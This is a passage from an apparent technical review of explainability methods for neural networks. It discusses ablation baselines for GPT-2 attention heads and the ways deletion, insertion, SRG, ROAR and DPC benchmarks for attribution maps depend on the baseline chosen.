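Suppose that four feature maps each respond to one region of the car image. Ablation-CAM then works like occlusion, removing one feature map at a time, and gives weights of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0. Score-CAM shows one region at a time, so the score rises above that of the hidden image by 0.6 for each wheel, 0.3 for the third region and 0 for the fourth. If both wheels must be visible to raise the score, Ablation-CAM gives each wheel 0.6, while Score-CAM gives each wheel 0.

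### Concepts in CRAFT

A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the network recognised there. Fel suggests this is one reason attribution maps helped users so little in complex cases. His method, CRAFT, extracts concepts from a network and then estimates how important each one is.

To find concepts, CRAFT collects a layer's activations for many image crops and approximates them as weighted sums of a few recurring patterns. One pattern might correspond to wheels and another to grass. Each image then has a short list of numbers measuring how much of each pattern it contains. CRAFT multiplies these numbers by random mask values, which masks concepts instead of grid cells. It then rebuilds the activations, runs the remaining layers and computes total Sobol indices from the outputs.

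With ten or twenty concepts instead of 121 grid cells, the Sobol estimator needs far fewer queries. However, the concepts only approximate the activations, and the indices can't measure what the approximation leaves out. A person also has to look at examples and decide what each concept stands for.

### What to put in place of a component

Researchers who study language models switch off components such as attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They call this ablation, and it raises the baseline problem again:

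| Replacement | Value of the component | Nearest equivalent for images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Black |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | The dataset's mean colour |
| Resampled | Its value on a random other input | A patch from another photograph |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input with the key detail changed | An edited copy of the region |
| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the output least | None |

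Zero is often a poor replacement value because a component's output may never be near it. Suppose a component outputs 9 or 11 equally often and the next layer uses the difference from 10. Replacing the output with zero gives a mean squared error of 101, almost all of it because zero is so far from the usual values. Resampling the output gives an error of 2. Using the mean gives an error of 1, which comes from not knowing whether the output was 9 or 11.

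Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component told later layers about the input. Spoofing is the harm from false or inconsistent information in the replacement, an internal form of missingness bias. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component $A$ with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

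where $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M_A(X, a)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement only mixes constants, and the average over a mixture can't be lower than the value for the best constant in it. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

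The constant still depends on the inputs used to fit it. Optimal ablation measures how much a component helps the model distinguish between those inputs. If every prompt in a dataset ends with a name, a head that always signals "a name comes next" can be replaced by a constant without making the model's predictions worse. That head would score as unimportant even though the predictions depend on its signal.

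### When the replacement changes the ranking

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. The prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They used counterfactual ablation, which swaps in other names, as the reference because it has little effect on the rest of the sentence.

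| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 18% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation was therefore avoidable, and the ranking of the components also changed considerably.

A test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2-XL shows which layers this affects. The prompts had the form "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Li and Janson disrupted the subject using a fitted constant instead of the random noise that an earlier method adds. They then restored the original activations of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned.

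| Attention layers restored at the last token | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best group of five | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With noise, most layers seemed to contribute a little, but with the constant, the effect was concentrated in a few late layers, most strongly in layers 30 to 34. Li and Janson fitted the constant so that restoring a component would recover as much as possible, which favours high scores. But they measured the effect on prompts they had not used for fitting, and the middle layers still scored close to zero, so the fitting alone can't explain the difference.

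Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B using zero ablation. They set random sets of attention heads to zero in three layers at a time and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. Keeping the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected with a lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in late layers than in early ones. Finding heads that work well together is useful for making a model smaller. It is less certain that the interactions belong to the intact model, since setting several heads to zero at once may produce values that later layers never normally receive.

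### Backup behaviour

Switching off one component can have little effect because another compensates. Researchers studying the task with Mary and John in GPT-2-small found that some heads copy the right name to the output, and that other heads begin to do so when those are switched off.

Suppose head A adds 0.6 to the output and a later head B adds nothing, but B adds the 0.6 if A is removed. Removing either head alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. This is the OR from the car example, and single ablations miss it for the same reason that occlusion misses the wheels.

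Averaging over many masks is a less satisfying remedy here. It gives A and B 0.3 each, the same as the two wheels. But both wheels are visible in the original photograph, whereas B does nothing in the ordinary run, so half of the credit goes to a head that would have contributed only if something else had failed.

Inside a network, one can separate the two cases by recording B's ordinary activation and holding B at that value while removing A. B then can't react, so the output falls by 0.6, and the whole drop is attributed to A. Removing B while A works normally still changes nothing. The frozen run measures what each head contributed to this prediction, while ordinary ablation measures whether the rest of the model can compensate for its removal.

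## How can an attribution be tested when the test also masks the input?

Deletion and insertion scores test a map by hiding or restoring pixels in the map's order of importance, so the tester has to choose a baseline to fill the hidden pixels, just as a user of LIME or RISE does. If the test and the method share a baseline, the method has an advantage because it has already measured how the model reacts to that fill.

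A small change to the two-region linear model from the section on baselines shows this. Region A still has value 0.9 and weight 2, but region B now has value 0.5 and weight 4, so the output is 3.8. Occlusion with black gives A 1.8 and B 2.0, which puts B first. Occlusion with white gives −0.2 and −2.0, which puts A first. These are the deletion scores of the two maps, where lower is better:

| Map | Test with black | Test with white |
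|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black (B first) | 1.85 | 5.35 |
| Occlusion with white (A first) | 1.95 | 4.45 |

Each map does better than the other when the test masks the input with the colour used to make that map. Both maps describe the model correctly, but a researcher who tests only with black would conclude that black is the better baseline for occlusion.

The test can also go wrong when it and the method use different baselines. Klotz and colleagues point out that scores of this kind have the same weaknesses as masking methods. In their satellite image, a black rectangle over farmland raised the score for "agricultural land". A deletion test with black would therefore penalise any map that ranked those fields first, whether or not the model relies on them.

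Besides the baseline, the tester chooses how much to remove at each step, in what order to remove it, how to measure the change in the output and how to summarise the curve. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists many variants of the test that differ in these choices. According to the catalogue, insertion is deletion in reverse. Restoring the most important pixels first produces the same images as removing the least important first, if the baseline is the same. Deletion tests whether the top pixels are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

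### How much the rankings change

*Back to the Baseline* measured the effect of the baseline on real networks. For deletion, it scored more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the test with different baselines. There were 11 baselines in all:

- random noise, either uniform or Gaussian
- a single colour, such as black, a random colour, or the mean or median of the dataset
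- the image's own mean colour, or its own pixels in shuffled order
- versions of the image with its spatial frequencies scrambled

The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that made a favoured method look good. Insertion rankings, computed from 14,000 explanations, were much steadier. On a vision transformer, with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, deletion rankings were just as unstable, and insertion rankings were somewhat less steady than on the ResNet.

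The steadiness of insertion is less reassuring than it seems, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The researchers measured this distance at each step of both tests, using the network's activations to compare the masked image with the nearest training image.

The shapes of the curves probably explain part of this difference. The area under a curve grows fastest where the output is high. In deletion, this is mostly in the first few steps, when the image is nearly complete, whereas in insertion the output can rise early and stay high while much of the image is still covered. According to *Back to the Baseline*, insertion therefore favours maps that bring the image out of this unfamiliar, covered state in the fewest steps. The same maps could do this well with every baseline, so a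 ranking that stays the same across baselines isn't evidence that the best-scoring maps are accurate.

### The linear case and a reversed sign

*Back to the Baseline* also argues that the problem exists even for linear models. With a baseline of zero, removing a pixel lowers the model's output by the pixel's value times its weight, so the best deletion order runs from the largest product to the smallest. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all rank pixels this way when they also use a baseline of zero, so the test gives them the same score. The plain gradient ranks pixels by weight alone and scores worse whenever that order differs.

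The paper's other proposition is that the plain gradient gives the lowest deletion score when the baseline adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each masked pixel. The proof doesn't support this. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel raises the output by half the pixel's weight on average. The deletion score is therefore lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights are masked first and the largest increases come last, which is the opposite of the gradient's order.

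In the example above, noise adds 1 to the average output when it masks A and 2 when it masks B. Masking A first raises the average output from 3.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.8, while masking B first raises it from 3.8 to 5.8 and then to 6.8. The gradient masks B first because B has the larger weight, so the gradient gets the worse score. The paper's claim would hold if the noise had a negative average. If the average were zero, masking would leave the expected output unchanged and every order would tie. The paper makes the same error when it extends the claim to insertion.

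Even after the correction, the choice of baseline determines which map scores best on the test, because the best order depends on both values and weights when the baseline is zero but only on weights when masking adds noise.

### Removing information without leaving the data

*Back to the Baseline* proposes two criteria for a good baseline. The baseline should remove the information in the masked region, measured by how far the network's raw class scores fall. It should also keep the image close to the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training image. No existing baseline met both criteria. Those that removed more information moved the image further from the training data.

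A further check tested the network on images completely covered by the baseline. An empty image should give every class nearly the same score, but the ResNet50 often predicted one class with high confidence.

The paper argues against using inpainting to escape the trade-off, even though inpainted images look realistic, and does not include it among the 11 baselines. In one example, the inpainter replaces snow with more snow, as in the earlier wolf case, so correctly ranking the snow first does not improve a map's deletion score. In another, a diffusion model fills in two very different masks, one scattered at random and one structured, and produces nearly identical pictures. The maps corresponding to these masks would therefore get similar deletion scores.

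The paper's own solution is to compute a separate baseline image for each network. It searches for an image that produces no activation in the layer just before the output:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image from wave patterns. The strengths $r$ of the patterns stay fixed at the dataset average, so the image has some of the statistics of a photograph. The search changes only the patterns' positions, or phases, $\varphi$. The resulting images looked quite different for each of nine networks.

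This baseline gave a better trade-off than the existing ones, but its advantage on the first criterion partly follows from how it is constructed. If the last layer receives only zeros, the class scores reduce to that layer's constant terms, which are bound to be small but may differ between classes. The search also makes the network inactive only for the complete baseline image, so when a test pastes part of that image into a photograph, the network may respond to the edges or to the combination. The better trade-off therefore doesn't show that rankings made with this baseline are more accurate.

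### R-OMS and the opposite reading of a falling score

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) score the reliability of masked images with R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope). They hide regions in random order, record the probability of the original class after each step and average these probabilities. A high score means that the model still assigns a high probability to the original class when parts of the image are hidden. They interpret this as evidence that the model can handle the fill that replaces the hidden regions.

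Two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture reacted very differently to patches of the mean colour because they had been trained differently. The one trained on heavily altered images, among others, stayed confident even when much of the picture was missing. People therefore can't judge by eye whether a fill will disturb a network.

Diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS scores. Patches from other training photographs scored low, probably because they didn't match the rest of the image. On a vision transformer, diffusion fills scored about the same as deleting the tokens. The choice of fill affected the score most, and the shape of the regions affected it least.

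*Back to the Baseline* treats a large fall in the class scores as successful removal, while Blücher and colleagues treat a very similar measurement, a large fall in the original class's probability, as a warning that the images are unreliable. Either interpretation can be right, since a fall alone doesn't show whether the evidence is gone or the fill has confused the model. Likewise, a high R-OMS doesn't distinguish a model that handles the gaps well from a fill that has restored the hidden object, as happened with the rose hips in the inpainting section.

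### Combining both ends of the ranking

Blücher and colleagues then tested how much the rankings of attribution methods vary. They combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two networks into 40 versions of the test. Using 100 ImageNet images, they ranked five gradient-based or related white-box methods and a random order. The test produced 17 different rankings when it removed the most important regions first and 23 when it removed the least important first.

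The two masking orders could give contradictory rankings. When masked regions were filled with patches from other photographs, integrated gradients ranked best of three methods if the most important regions were masked first, and worst if the least important were masked first. With diffusion fills, these rankings were reversed.

Part of the explanation is how much room each test leaves for improvement. Let $R$ be the average area for a random order, $A_{\text{most}}$ the area when the most important regions go first and $A_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least important do. A good map should make $A_{\text{most}}$ small and $A_{\text{least}}$ large. If $R$ is 0.8, a map can improve on chance by up to 0.8 in one direction but only 0.2 in the other. If $R$ is 0.2, the limits swap. Adding the two improvements removes $R$ from the result:

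$$(R - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - R) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

They call this difference the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG. Pihlgren and Främling used the same kind of score in their comparison of segmentation and smoothing. SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

In the car example, SRG is 0.225 for every order that puts the sky last, wherever the windscreen comes among the wheels. Deletion and insertion each give different scores to some of these orders, but SRG, which combines them, favours neither the wheels nor the windscreen, consistent with their equal Shapley values.

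SRG can't remove every disagreement between baselines, because it corrects only for the height of the random curve. In the linear example, the order that starts with B still scores higher with a black baseline (0.10 against −0.10), while the order that starts with A scores higher with a white one (0.90 against −0.90).

*Back to the Baseline* found the same on a real network. With 12 methods and ten baselines, SRG rankings still depended on the baseline, and the paper judges them to be as unstable as deletion and insertion rankings. It suggests that Blücher and colleagues had not included baselines that remove enough information. Testing twice as many methods also gives more chances for two of them to swap ranks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the instability came from the new baselines.

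### How large is the advantage of a matching fill?

Blücher and colleagues also measured the circularity directly. They computed Shapley values with four different fills and tested each set with all four, scoring the results by SRG and, separately, by the gain from removing the most important regions first. Shapley values computed with the same fill as the test scored best in six of the eight comparisons and came within 0.002 of the best in the other two.

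The next table gives SRG scores for a ResNet50 with 25 regions. The test filled each masked area from the surrounding pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a white-box method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

| Method | SRG (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
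| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
| Prediction difference analysis, same fill as the test | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Random order | 0 |

Using the same fill as the test raised the Shapley values' score by 0.07, but they led the other methods even without it, so the shared baseline doesn't explain their whole advantage here. However, the Shapley values also used the same 25 regions as the test and, like the test scores, came from partly hidden images. The white-box methods scored each pixel, and the researchers had to average those scores within each region.

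### Retraining on the masked images

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tries to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. It removes the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the modified images and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information. The new network has seen masked images throughout its training, so the drop should no longer be due to their unfamiliarity.

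Blücher and colleagues note that training on masked images takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten methods at five levels of removal would require training 50 networks. Masking methods need especially heavy computation to test this way, because ROAR needs a map for every training image. At 1,000 queries per image, LIME would need 1.3 billion queries for the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet before the first new network could start training.

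ROAR's result also describes the retrained networks instead of the original. If a model looks only at headlight A of the car whose two headlights always match, a correct map puts A first. But when ROAR removes A from every photograph and retrains, the new network can learn to use B and lose no accuracy, so the correct map would get no credit. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. A network can learn to recognize a bird from its black silhouette, even if no pixel of the bird remains.

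### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to use a model or dataset whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by limiting their text classifiers to ten words, and the D-RISE test did it with coloured dots. Nishankar and colleagues list two benchmarks built on synthetic images, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds. Such tests can compare a map with the known features without masking the input again.

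Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, doubt that results on synthetic data necessarily apply to real data. A classifier that depends on one planted dot is simpler than one that has learned a thousand classes from photographs. Knowing the model completely also doesn't always settle which map is right. We know the full formula for the car, yet occlusion and Shapley values give the wheels different scores because they measure different things.

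Iselborn and colleagues show how this affects the usual removal test. They distinguish methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as integrated gradients, from local methods that describe the effect of a small change, such as the plain gradient. For a linear model, the gradient consists of the weights, so it is a correct local explanation. But in their test, which replaced features with the mean, the gradient did hardly better than a random ranking.

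Researchers tested seven explanation methods on 8,290 credit records and 77,227 photographs of skin lesions, using one linear model and one neural network for each dataset. Varying the methods' settings gave 4,744 configurations. Methods that compare the input with a baseline scored higher on all four models. Integrated gradients scored lower on the neural networks when the researchers removed its baseline by leaving out the multiplication by the change in each feature.

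Their alternative, directed prediction change (DPC), takes into account the direction in which the test moves each feature:

$$\mathrm{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\cdot\big(f(x^{(t)}) - f(x^{(t-1)})\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of the feature replaced at step $t$, $\delta_i$ is the change in its value, and $x^{(t)}$ is the input after that step. The product is positive when the output moves in the direction the attribution predicts. In the two-region example, replacing B with white raises the output by 2.0. The ordinary deletion test counts this rise against a map that ranks B first. DPC counts it in favour of the gradient, because a positive weight predicts that a higher value will raise the output.

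With DPC, the gradient became the best method on the linear models, while a Shapley-based method often did worse than random on the credit records. DPC therefore has its own bias toward local methods, and Iselborn and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. Reporting both needs no extra model queries because they are computed from the same masked inputs.

Infidelity, an existing test, adds random noise and checks how well the attributions predict the change in output. DPC used 40 queries per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity, and ran about ten times faster. It also gives the same result every time. Across the four models, the two tests agreed moderately, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 in absolute value. When the comparison covered only different settings of LIME, the agreement disappeared on one model and reversed on another.

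DPC worked less well on images. Each step replaces many pixels at once, and their directions can cancel when the test adds them up to find a single sign. DPC also still replaces features with a baseline, so it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### Scrambled weights and human outlines

Randomisation tests don't mask the input. They scramble the network's weights and check whether the attribution map changes, since a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. Klotz and colleagues found measures of this kind more stable than deletion-style scores on satellite images. Randomisation tests are useful for exposing white-box methods that mostly trace edges in the picture. A masking method will usually pass because it uses only the network's outputs, which change with the weights, so the test is little help in deciding whether LIME is better than RISE.

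Localisation scores such as the pointing game need no baseline either, but they measure agreement with human annotations rather than with the model. Klotz and colleagues add that these scores are unreliable when a class covers a large area. If farmland fills most of a scene, nearly any map will agree with the annotated outline.

Nishankar and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary photographs in their 2026 benchmark. The boxes around the objects were so large that even a random point scored 0.61 in the pointing game. On ResNet50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92.

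They then measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell within the object's exact outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map. On three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score of 1.00, it scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on this stricter measure. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. They tested only gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family this way, so we don't know how LIME or RISE would score.

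### One benchmark on eight networks

The same benchmark tested whether a ranking of methods on one network holds on another, using eight networks that differed in size and design. The pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention, the correlation was only 0.17.

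Grad-CAM's results changed the most among the widely used methods. It scored 0.98 on ResNet50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score for a random point. LIME stayed between 0.80 and 0.94 on all eight networks, perhaps because it doesn't use their internal structure. Some of the changes in ranking could be noise, since tiny differences decide the order when many methods score near the maximum.

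Nishankar and colleagues had less success with faithfulness. For one measure, faithfulness correlation, they hid random sets of pixels and checked whether the fall in the output matched the total attribution of the hidden pixels. The average scores were all between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test showed no consistent difference between methods ($p = 0.57$).

The settings may explain this result. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so hiding it would usually change the output very little. Each correlation was also computed from only 20 sets. If there were no relation, such a correlation would vary by about 0.23 from one image to the next, and the measured variation was 0.22 to 0.25. The measure is therefore almost indistinguishable from noise for a single image.

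The benchmark also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it. A region that lowers the class score is then treated as support for the class, which puts methods with signed scores at a disadvantage. A second measure of faithfulness separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. On that measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet50 and −0.093 on MaxViT, a transformer.

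The benchmark's localisation results are still a reason to be cautious about older comparisons. RISE, the Sobol method and HSIC attribution were scored for deletion and insertion on convolutional networks, so they may rank differently on transformers, which have since become common.
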